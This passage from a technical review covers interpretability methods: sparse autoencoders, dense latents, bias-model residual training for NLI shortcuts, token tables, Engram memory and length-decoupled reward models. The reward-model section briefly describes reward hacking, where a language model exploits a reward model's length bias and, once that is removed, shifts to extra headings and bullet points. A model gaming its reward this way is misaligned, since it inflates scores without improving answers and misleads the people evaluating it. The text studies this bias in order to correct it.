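Token, position and context signals belong to the model, but they may still make other signals harder to find. An SAE has a limited number of features and can use only a few at a time, so a large, predictable signal takes up capacity that rarer concepts need. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. A standard SAE treats each token independently, so it has to represent this shared information again at each one. The paper proposes modelling the predictable part first, then looking for sparse features in what remains.

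Li and Subramani's results suggest a similar problem for circuits. They built circuits from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Disabling a task's own circuit usually hurt performance more than disabling a random set of components of the same size and type. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit with one of the two methods, and by 5.4 points more with the other. A researcher studying what is special about addition would learn little from a circuit that also supports multiple-choice science questions.

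Looking at individual neurons didn't solve this. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Accounting for the shared machinery first might make the task-specific part easier to find. But Li and Subramani didn't show that the shared machinery mainly handles token identity or position, and the model still needs it to do addition.

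### Are dense latents noise?

SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens are called dense latents, and researchers disagree about whether to remove them. They are often hard to interpret, and they conflict with the idea that each feature should be active only occasionally. Smith and colleagues traced them partly to the training penalty, which depends on the average frequency of all the features but not on how unequal the frequencies are. Ten features that are each active on 5% of tokens receive the same penalty as one active on 41% and nine active on 1% each.

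They therefore added a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. With $f_i$ as the frequency of feature $i$ and $f_0$ as a constant, the new penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \left(f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{f_0}\right).$$

If $f_0$ is 0.1, the total penalty is now 0.75 for the ten equal features and about 2.19 for the unequal set. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, this penalty removed most dense latents with only a modest loss in reconstruction. Interpretability scores, weighted by how often each feature was active, tended to improve.

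Smith and colleagues doubted whether this was progress, because the penalty might only break a dense latent into several rarer features that are just as hard to interpret. A reader discussing *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their work that introduced the penalty, objected that dense latents might span a real group of directions that the model uses constantly. Splitting those latents could then improve the scores while making the description of the model worse. The researchers replied that this was plausible.

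Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure. They trained an SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what remained learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result held for two dictionary sizes.

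This is good evidence that something in the activations produces dense latents, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. The SAE also affects how the signal appears, because a latent's strength can't be negative. It therefore needs two latents to represent a direction along which the activations vary both ways. Sun and colleagues found that most of the densest latents came in such opposite pairs.

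Sun and colleagues compared dense latents with known properties of the text to find out what the latents represent. Some tracked the distance from the start of the input, the paragraph or the sentence. The ones that tracked paragraphs didn't respond to line breaks inserted only for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph structure. A bias model that counted tokens since the last line break would describe them incorrectly. In a late layer, about a fifth of the dense latents made next tokens starting with a particular letter more or less likely.

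Sun and colleagues had causal evidence that another group of latents helps control the model's confidence. These latents are active much of the time and have no obvious meaning in the text. They lie in directions that barely affect which next token the model predicts, so they could easily be mistaken for noise. But they add to the overall size of the activations, and the model rescales its activations by their size before predicting. A larger value in these directions therefore shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less confident. When the researchers removed one such direction, the model's confidence changed. The effect was much smaller when they also held the rescaling fixed.

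Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, mostly in a single model, and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features. It is therefore hard to justify either penalising all dense latents or keeping every one as a meaningful feature.

### When the supposed nuisance does the work

More recent evidence also suggests that features without a clear meaning can matter to the computation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of three language models to predict which features would steer attention in the next layer, whether or not those features corresponded to recognisable tokens. They then set each of these features to zero, and compared the effect with that of removing a feature of similar size active at the same position. For features predicted to direct which positions a token attends to, the typical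 effect on attention was at least 43 times that of removing the comparison feature. Liu and Deng tested the features on the text that activated them most, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary text.

In the two Gemma models, features without a clear token meaning tended to play a larger part in attention than features with one. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, features that detected input tokens could instead have higher attention weights. Removing token identity there could remove much of what determines where the model attends next.

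Some tasks consist entirely of tracking position and formatting. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model adds up token lengths to keep a running count of characters, and attention heads then transform this count to help determine where the line should end. Subtracting everything that position and layout could predict before looking for this mechanism would have removed it.

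The same would happen with the circuit that completes "Mrs Dalloway". It copies whatever followed the earlier "Mrs", so it depends on token identity and relative position, and neither can be a nuisance when the question is how the model makes this prediction. They could still be nuisances when looking for a feature that represents the character herself. A model of the token and position effects can then help show what a candidate feature adds, but any description of how the language model works has to include those effects.

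## Has the same construction been used to train language models?

Language models have been trained with the same construction, but mostly to improve predictions. In 2019, three groups trained language models alongside a small model of a known shortcut and discarded the small model before testing. They combined the two models' outputs the way ChromBPNet combines profiles. Later designs gave word frequency, common phrases or answer length its own component. All of these designs involve training a new model, so they can't directly explain an existing one. They give some idea of what a language model learns when another component handles part of the task.

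### Word overlap as a nuisance signal

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses in the two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and their habits left shortcuts that a model can use. For example, they often produced a contradiction by adding "not". In MNLI, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it, so a model can often guess "entailment" from word overlap alone.

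The HANS test set exposes this shortcut with pairs such as the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis doesn't follow. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, first train a bias model on features that are too limited for the task, such as word overlap. They freeze it, add its scores to those of a residual model, and train the residual model on the sum. At test time they use the residual model alone. The combined probability of label $k$ is

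$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k^{\text{res}}\,p_k^{\text{bias}}}{\sum_j p_j^{\text{res}}\,p_j^{\text{bias}}}.$$

This is ChromBPNet's profile rule applied to three labels instead of 1,000 positions. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses the same product. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) also uses it, but trains both models at the same time and gives the bias model its own loss.

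Suppose word overlap is complete and the bias model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to entailment, neutral and contradiction. An initially flat residual model leaves these unchanged. As in ChromBPNet, the gradient for each logit is the predicted value minus the observed one. If the correct answer is entailment, the gradient for that logit is −0.2, compared with −0.67 without the bias model. If the correct answer is neutral, as it is for the doctor and the lawyer, the three gradients are +0.8, −0.9 and +0.1. The residual model therefore learns most from the pairs that the bias model misclassifies.

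ChromBPNet's bias model trains on closed chromatin, where there is little biology to learn. But He, Zha and Wang train theirs on the same sentence pairs as the residual model, and rely on its limited input to stop it from learning the task.

This doesn't always work. One of their bias models treated each sentence as an unordered collection of words. It reached 81.2% accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.2%, so it had probably learned a good deal about meaning. Using it to train BERT, an early Google language model, lowered BERT's SNLI accuracy from 90.8% to 84.7%. A smaller network's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. ChromBPNet has the same problem when its bias model learns transcription factor motifs.

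### Gains on HANS and losses on ordinary data

Clark et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. each trained BERT on MNLI with a bias model that used word-overlap features. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, first with ordinary training and then with each method.

| Method | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Product, Clark and colleagues | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Reweighting, Clark and colleagues | 62.4 → 69.2 | 84.2 → 83.5 |
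| Product, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 → 66.3 | 84.5 → 84.2 |
| Focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 → 69.3 | 84.5 → 84.0 |

When He, Zha and Wang used a bias model built on hand-picked features, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on overlapping pairs that are not entailments. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. Some loss on ordinary data is expected, because the shortcut helps there.

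Reweighting and focal loss did better on HANS than the product, even though neither combines two predictions. Both train the residual model on its own predictions and give less weight to examples that the bias model gets right. The gains on HANS therefore show that concentrating on hard examples helps, but are not good evidence that the product separates a shortcut from the rest of the task.

All three papers evaluated the residual model by its predictions. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also found that training the residual model this way made its losses on individual examples less correlated with the bias model's. But none of the three papers interpreted the features or computations the residual model learned.

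### When the residual model cancels the bias model

Multiplying the probabilities is justified if the shortcut and the remaining information are independent once the correct label is known. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that breaks this assumption. They started each hypothesis with a token that pointed to one of the three labels and ended it with a marker. In 80% of examples, the marker was 0 and the token pointed to the correct label 90% of the time. In the rest, the marker was 1 and the token was random.

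The bias model received only the first token, so it relied on that token in every example. The residual model also received the marker, and learned to subtract the bias model's expected output whenever the marker was 1. This made the residual model avoid the label that the token pointed to. When tested alone on those examples, it gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, though the token was random and the figure should have been about 33%.

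Clark and colleagues fixed this by letting the residual model decide how far to trust the bias model on each example $x$:

$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\log p^{\text{res}} + g(x)\,\log p^{\text{bias}}\big).$$

The learned weight $g(x)$ was about 0 when the marker was 1 and about 1.9 otherwise, and the 22.5% rose to 34.5%.

However, a trainable weight makes the split ambiguous again, because the residual model can learn the shortcut itself and set $g$ to zero. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with misleading sentences added to each passage. The average weight was only 0.13, and the score didn't improve. Adding a penalty that forced the model to use the bias model raised the average weight to 5.16 and the score from 42.5 to 51.8, but the score on ordinary passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9. Clark and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty using the test set,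 so the reported gain is probably somewhat too high.

### The bias inside debiased models

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined the internal representations of the residual models. They trained BERT with several of these methods, including the product and focal loss. For each model, they then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from BERT's summary activations for a sentence pair whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise.

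They measured how many bits it would take to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help. Half of the pairs had full overlap, so 10,000 answers would take 10,000 bits without a probe. A compression of 4 means the probe cuts this to 2,500 bits.

Compression for word overlap on MNLI was 1.4 for a BERT with random weights, 1.9 for the pretrained model and 3.2 after ordinary training on the task. For the debiased models it ranged from 3.6 to 4.9. The model with a compression of 4.9 scored 74% on the HANS pairs with word overlap but no entailment, compared with 39% after ordinary training. Its predictions therefore relied much less on overlap, even though overlap was easier to detect in its activations. Strengthening the debiasing raised compression further. Compression for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, generally changed little, so the methods didn't make everything easier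 to extract.

On SNLI, however, two of the debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary one. Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated robustness with compression for seven combinations of dataset and bias. Six of the correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, but the one for negation words on MNLI was −0.26. Each correlation used only six to eight models.

One possible explanation is that the residual model needs to represent the shortcut to work around it. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, it could cancel the bias model's output only by predicting that output. A model that detects when word overlap is misleading may likewise have to represent word overlap.

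This result matters because researchers usually interpret language models through their activations. ChromBPNet's contribution scores depend on the output, so a preference that the residual model represents but doesn't use doesn't affect them. But an SAE could still devote features to word overlap after the model's predictions had stopped depending on it. The probe results show that this information is available to an SAE, but not that the debiased models use it.

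Debiasing does not always have this effect. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) used the same kind of probe to compare several debiasing methods. The earlier methods again made several biases easier to extract than ordinary training did, but the paper's own method, DCT, made them harder to extract on SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

### Giving word frequency its own component

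A language model's final layer can include a fixed number for each token, which is added to the token's logit whatever the context. Many models leave these numbers out. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, include them and set each one to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text before training begins. If the context gives token $y$ a logit of $a_y$ and its frequency is $f_y$, then

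$$p(y \mid \text{context}) \propto e^{a_y}\, f_y.$$

This is another product of two distributions, but here the bias model is just a list of word frequencies. Meister and colleagues didn't freeze the list, but it barely changed during training. Ordinary models also learn word frequencies early in training. However, even when they have such a list, its values hardly move from where they start, so the models must store the frequencies elsewhere in the network.

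The experiments covered only translation. On five of six datasets, models with the new starting point translated as well as or better than models with standard ones. Meister and colleagues then removed the fixed numbers from a trained model and examined the remaining probabilities. A model normally gives correct tokens higher probabilities when they are common, but this trend reversed once the fixed numbers were removed. They took this as evidence that the rest of the network may specialise in things other than frequency.

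I think the reversal also shows that the residual part still depends on token frequency, because it has to supply the ratio of a token's probability in context to its overall frequency. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and the model gives it a probability of 50%, the ratio is 10. If a rare name makes up one token in a million and the model gives it 10%, the ratio is 100,000. Even a perfect split therefore leaves outputs that depend on how rare each token is. Meister and colleagues examined only these probabilities and didn't interpret the network's features.

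### A neural network on top of phrase counts

An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it, using counts of how often each sequence occurs in the training text. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *N-gram Is Back*, trained neural models to learn what a 5-gram model, which uses the previous four words, does not capture. They multiplied the 5-gram model's log probabilities by a fixed weight and added them to the neural model's logits.

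They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the 5-gram model had a perplexity of 116.4, and a small GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, had 22.2. Training GPT-2 on the residual lowered this to 21.3. Averaging the two models' probabilities instead gave 60.2, so how the models were combined mattered a great deal.

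The n-gram model is also easy to replace. Li and colleagues trained one neural model on text from five subject areas, with a separate 5-gram model for each. The average perplexity was 35.3, compared with 40.9 for GPT-2 alone and 34.4 for separate copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on each subject. ChromBPNet's users also choose a bias model to suit the experiment. However, they remove it before interpretation, while Li and colleagues keep the n-gram model when making predictions.

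A 5-gram model can capture facts, so not everything it predicts should be treated as a nuisance. It could predict "Paris" after "capital of France is", and a neural model trained on the residual would then get a weaker training signal for this fact. Someone who interpreted only the neural part might conclude that the system hasn't learned it. Li and colleagues suggest using the n-gram model to help explain the neural model's decisions, but leave this to future work.

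### A lookup table inside the network

Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, moves phrase statistics from the output into the middle of the network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) that language models waste their early layers rebuilding common phrases. In an example from earlier work, a model needs about six layers to turn the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of the person. At first it represents only Wales the country.

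Engram instead looks up the last two or three tokens in a large table. It first merges variants of the same word, such as "Apple" and "apple", then uses a fixed formula to turn each short sequence into several table addresses. The vectors stored there form a single memory vector $e_t$ for position $t$. This vector depends only on the last few tokens, so the network uses the wider context in its activations $h_t$ to decide how much of the memory to let in:

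$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h_t)\cdot\operatorname{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $W_K$ is a learned matrix, $d$ is the number of activations, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The network then adds $\alpha_t W_V e_t$ to its activations, where $W_V$ is another learned matrix. The original version also blends in the results from nearby positions.

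To test the design, Cheng and colleagues moved 5.7 billion of a model's 27 billion parameters from its ordinary processing units into Engram tables, keeping the total size and the computation per token the same. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The larger gain in reasoning fits the idea that the tables free the rest of the network for other work.

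Cheng and colleagues also applied the model's final output layer to the activations at each earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions were closer to the final one in the Engram model than in the ordinary model, and the difference was largest in the first layers. When they compared how the two models' layers represented a set of named entities, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary one.

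This is the most detailed look at the remaining network in any of these designs, but it doesn't identify any features. It used the last token of each name, where a phrase lookup should help most, so the shift may be smaller in ordinary text. The comparison also doesn't show that the early layers stopped representing phrases. The table adds phrase information directly to the activations, so an SAE trained on a later layer could still learn features for it. Comparing SAE features from the early layers of both models would be a better test.

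Engram also differs from a frozen bias model because its table is trained together with the rest of the network, and nobody removes the table before using the model. A researcher could subtract $\alpha_t W_V e_t$ at the layer where it enters, since its value is known exactly. But $\alpha_t$ depends on context, and every later layer has already used the result.

Engram could still be useful for interpretability because large models now contain it, so researchers can measure the table's contribution without training a model of their own. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in two Engram modules, which look up sequences of two, three and four tokens. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies this model and one from Alibaba's Qwen family that has the same kind of memory.

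### Reward models with a separate length score

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. People often prefer longer answers, so the reward model may favor length even when the extra text adds nothing.

*ODIN* (2024) gives a reward model two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$, both computed from the same internal features. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people chose. As with ChromBPNet's two networks, the sum alone can't determine the split, so ODIN adds a second loss,

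$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This pushes the quality score towards no correlation with length and the length score towards a perfect one. Another term keeps the two scores from reading the same direction in the features. After training, only the quality score is used to train the language model.

The rank correlation between reward and length was 0.42 in an ordinary reward model and 0.01 in ODIN's quality score, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. When people had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than guessing, compared with 82.4% when they had preferred the longer one. A score can have no overall correlation with length and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same question.

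The rule also assumes that quality and length are unrelated. If longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, the loss pushes the model to count some of that quality in the length score.

*ODIN* evaluates the quality score by its predictions and by the language models trained with it, but doesn't interpret the features behind it. Those features must still contain information about length, because the length score is also computed from them. *ODIN* describes an earlier design by Shen and colleagues (2023) that is closer to ChromBPNet. That design uses a small reward model to learn the biases and a larger one to learn the true reward.

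Later work still treats length as a separate problem. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues on correcting length bias after a reward model is trained. It also cites *Reward bias substitution*, whose subtitle states that "single-axis bias mitigations redirect optimization pressure". For example, a language model that can no longer raise its score by writing more might add headings and bullet points instead.

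## Can token identity and frequency be split off before features are read?

The designs above require training a new model. A researcher who wants to understand an existing model can't change its weights, but can change the SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, gave the SAE a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The table supplies the token's usual contribution to the activations, so the features no longer have to represent it. This table is the closest counterpart in language model interpretability to ChromBPNet's bias model.

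### Features that respond to a single word

Dooms and Wilhelm initially had the impression that most features in a public database responded to particular tokens rather than context. They looked through the first 21 features of a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. More than half responded to one token, such as "told" or "Pier", or to a few similar ones, such as "recipe" and "recipes". They estimate that 35 to 45% of this SAE's features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

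They give two reasons. First, activations in the middle of a text still look a lot like those of the latest token on its own. For 38,000 prompts, they compared the final activations with those that each token in the vocabulary produces without context. In every model and layer they tested, the closest match was the prompt's own last token, or a variant spelling of it, more than 20% of the time, even though the vocabularies contain 50,000 to 256,000 tokens.

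Second, some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others in the training text, so an SAE can lower its average error most by reconstructing the common ones accurately. The public SAE's errors were smaller for more frequent tokens, which fits this explanation.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also attributes the problem to the training objective, which measures how well an SAE reconstructs each token's activations separately. It proposes training SAEs on chunks of text instead.

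### One vector for each token

Let $x$ be the activations at a token $t$, $z$ the feature strengths and $\hat x$ the reconstruction. The tokenized SAE computes

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b+v_t.$$

The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, turns activations into feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, holds the direction of each feature. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are constants. The only nonstandard term is $v_t$, the table's vector for the current token. It is used only in the reconstruction, so a researcher who just wants feature strengths can ignore the table.

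Dooms and Wilhelm get the table's starting values by running the language model on each token, preceded only by the marker that opens a text. They multiply the resulting activations by a constant, usually 0.5, because the encoder and decoder also rebuild part of the activations from the start. The table then trains along with the rest of the SAE, but at a learning rate up to 100 times higher, because each entry changes only when its token appears.

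### Better reconstructions and fewer token features

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as accurately as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final error 6 to 10 times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested three layers of Pythia 1.4B, a larger open model. They replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose.

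| Layer of Pythia 1.4B | Ordinary SAE | Tokenized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

They trained these SAEs on only 70 million tokens, versus about 300 million for the main GPT-2 comparison. So the gap might narrow with more training, but they saw no sign of this during the runs.

Better reconstruction doesn't show that the features have changed, because a tokenized SAE is given the token's identity separately, while an ordinary SAE has to use some of its features to record it. To examine the features, Dooms and Wilhelm ran every token through the model without context and counted the features that responded strongly. In each tokenized SAE, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token.

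This test is less demanding than it looks, because the table started from the same context-free activations that the test uses, which left the features little to rebuild there. A feature that responds to "court" in every sentence, but not to "court" alone, would pass. Dead features, which almost never activate, pass automatically, and they made up between 10 and 50% of the features in layers 5 to 10. Tokenized SAEs had up to twice as many dead features as ordinary SAEs.

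Dooms and Wilhelm also rated the complexity of 20 features from each of five SAEs by hand, without knowing which SAE a feature came from. The scale ran from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). The table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. But the public SAE, which has no table, scored 2.5, so other differences in training also matter a lot. Twenty features are a tiny sample of the 12,288 in each of their SAEs, and they call the scores preliminary.

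One of the tokenized SAEs in the GPT-2 comparison also had a table that, by mistake, was never trained. This probably made that SAE's reconstructions worse. If it is also the SAE whose complexity rose from 1.1 to 2.9, even a fixed table was enough to change the features.

### How the table differs from a bias model

| | ChromBPNet | Tokenized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance signal | Tn5's sequence preference | Token identity |
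| Where it appears alone | Closed chromatin | A token without context |
| Bias component | Small network covering 81 letters | One vector per token |
| Rule of combination | Multiply profiles, add counts | Add vectors |
| During joint training | Frozen | Still training |
| Input to the interpreted part | Whole DNA sequence | Whole activation vector |
| Check on the bias component | Search for transcription factor motifs | Similarity to context-free activations |

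The context-free token corresponds to the background region. But like the naked DNA that Pampari and colleagues tested, it may not predict well what happens in context.

The trained tables suggest that a table frozen at full strength would have subtracted too much. Dooms and Wilhelm found that after training, the tables kept 50 to 60% of the context-free activation in GPT-2 and 40 to 45% in Pythia 1.4B. The directions changed less, with a median cosine similarity of 0.91 between a token's trained vector and its context-free activations (1 means the same direction).

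Training the table corrects the strength, but it also lets context into the table. For the word "court", suppose the activations contain a "legal" direction with a value of 1 in legal text and 0 elsewhere. The value without context is 0, and 90% of the occurrences of "court" are in legal text. If the table is frozen, a "legal" feature has to be active on those 90%. If the table is trained, its entry for "court" can rise to 1, and a "not legal" feature can cancel it in the other 10%. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the trained table's solution has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses features less often. A researcher would then find a "legal" feature that is inactive at "court" in a legal judgment, and a "not legal" feature that is active at "court" in tennis reports.

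Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens. The similarity of 0.91 suggests that training doesn't completely rewrite the entries, but they could still pick up some context. Before using their bias model, Liu and colleagues confirmed that it had learned no transcription factor motifs. The equivalent here would be to look for topic information in the table, for example by testing whether the entry for "court" changes when the SAE trains on sports news.

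The final table also depends on where training starts. In *Tokenized SAEs*, the forum post that introduced the method, Dooms and Wilhelm report that the share of context-free activation could settle near 0.3 from one starting value and near 0.5 from another. The run that ended near 0.5 also had lower losses, so the difference was partly a failure of optimisation. Still, someone reading the two SAEs would attribute different amounts of the same activations to the token.

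In one set of their runs, which varied the number of features, a bug froze the tables at their starting values, and these SAEs reconstructed less well than those with trained tables. This isn't a fair test of freezing, because the shared files from these runs have tables fixed at twice the context-free activations, about four times the strength that trained GPT-2 tables settle at. A better test would freeze the directions and fit only the overall strength, much as ChromBPNet rescales its bias model's counts before joint training.

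### Should the encoder subtract the token too?

The encoder still receives the complete activations, including the token information. This resembles ChromBPNet, whose residual model also receives every DNA letter that Tn5 responds to. In both cases, the bias component changes only how much the other part can reduce the training loss by learning a given pattern.

But ChromBPNet's residual model is a deep network, while an SAE feature is a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose legal context adds 1 to the sum for a "legal" feature, and the word "court" adds 0.6 because its vector partly overlaps with the feature. The threshold has to be at least 0.6 to keep the feature off when "court" appears in tennis reports. With a threshold of 0.6, the feature's strength in legal text is 1.0 at "court" but only 0.4 at "hearing", if "hearing" has no overlap. The feature's strength still depends on the token,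 although the table is supposed to account for that.

A commenter on the forum post suggested subtracting the table's vector before the encoder as well:

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b-v_t)+c\big).$$

In the example, the feature's sum is now 1 at both words in legal text and 0 in tennis reports. Dooms and Wilhelm thought the idea was worth trying, although they had expected the encoder to predict features better with the full information.

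They had already tried the more drastic step of removing the directions of all single tokens from the encoder. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally responds to "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in turn, given the words before each. Without the token directions, such features tended not to respond directly, which made them harder to interpret. A feature can depend on particular words and still represent more than those words, so an encoder with no access to tokens may miss it.

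### Fifty thousand extra vectors

Another commenter objected that the table gives the SAE much more capacity. The table has 768 numbers for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, or about 39 million, while the encoder and decoder together have about 19 million. An ordinary SAE with that many extra parameters might have improved as well.

Dooms and Wilhelm had a partial answer. A tokenized SAE with about 6,000 features reconstructed better than an ordinary one with about 49,000, and the two are roughly the same size when the tokenized SAE's table is counted. However, they trained the SAEs on only 130 million tokens, and the ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster at the end. The commenter proposed a longer run with matched sizes, and one fewer active feature for the tokenized SAE because its table always adds one vector. Dooms and Wilhelm agreed that this was fair. A commenter pointed out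 that even this comparison would not be exact, because a table entry is either on or off, while an ordinary feature can vary in strength.

About a quarter of the features in the large ordinary SAE were similar to vectors in the table. A large enough SAE learns many token vectors anyway, so storing them in a separate table becomes less important. The table still has the advantage that nobody needs to work out what its entries respond to.

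However, many entries are nearly the same. The median similarity between an entry and its closest neighbour is 0.89, partly because variants such as "The" and "the" already have similar activations. If the vectors for all digits point almost the same way, a later component in a circuit that reads the direction for the token "9" may be responding to numbers in general. A researcher can use the table to find exactly when "9" was present, but not whether the model processed it differently from "8".

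### Words that accompany reasoning

Token features also make it harder to find more abstract features. Researchers looking for reasoning features commonly compare step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and keep the features whose activations differ most. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so this method can pick out features that respond only to those words.

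Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to expect an SAE to pick out recurring words rather than reasoning. Suppose the activations during reasoning have two parts of equal overall size. One comes from a recurring word and always points in the same direction, with a size of 1. The other comes from the reasoning, varies from text to text, and spreads over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. If these directions are at right angles, the standard SAE objective shrinks each feature's strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets any strength below that to zero.

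With $\lambda = 0.6$, the word's feature keeps a strength of 0.7. The SAE detects a reasoning direction only if it exceeds 0.3, three times its typical size. By Ma and colleagues' formula, the SAE then recovers about 0.04% of the reasoning part, measured by squared size. The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. People searching for reasoning features hope that assumption is false, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

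For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into web text, typically three into a passage of 64 tokens. They measured the effect by Cohen's $d$, the difference in average activation divided by the typical spread:

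$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{injected}}-\bar a_{\text{baseline}}}{s}.$$

They tried eight ways of inserting tokens, including pairs and triples, and kept the largest effect. They classed a feature as token-driven if $d$ was at least 0.8 and as context-dependent if it was below 0.2.

In the 14 main combinations, 45 to 90% of features responded at least weakly to inserted tokens, and 23 to 66% counted as fully token-driven. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that real reasoning text produced. The effect was much weaker in the older Gemma 2 models, where 1 to 8% of features were fully token-driven and around half were context-dependent.

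Ma and colleagues also measured how much of each feature's activation fell on a few tokens. Depending on the combination, 30 to 78% of the features had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only 32% of the features were this concentrated, but 90% responded to inserted tokens. A feature can respond to a few inserted tokens and still spread its activation over many others, so a list of its top tokens can't replace the insertion test.

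The injection test shows that words are enough to activate many of these features, but not that the features detect only words. A model given "Let's break this down" may start to process the text as the beginning of an explanation, and a feature that tracked this would also activate. Putting the tokens at the start of the passage most often worked best, and the baseline was text with nothing inserted. A baseline with unrelated tokens in the same place would be better.

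Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, look for counterexamples for 248 of the context-dependent features. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. One feature that seemed to track breaking a problem into steps also activated on instructions for ironing the collars of a shirt "separately". None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

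This result is hard to interpret without also testing a feature that should pass. To pass, a single feature must respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else. If the model spreads reasoning over many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge it might, every feature would fail even though the model represents reasoning.

A token table would help with only part of this problem. It could account for the usual effect of the word "wait", so no feature would have to represent it, but it has no entry for a pattern such as "First, I need to", which depends on several tokens in order. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences, as Engram does inside a language model, but the number of possible entries grows very quickly with length.

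### Naming features by tokens

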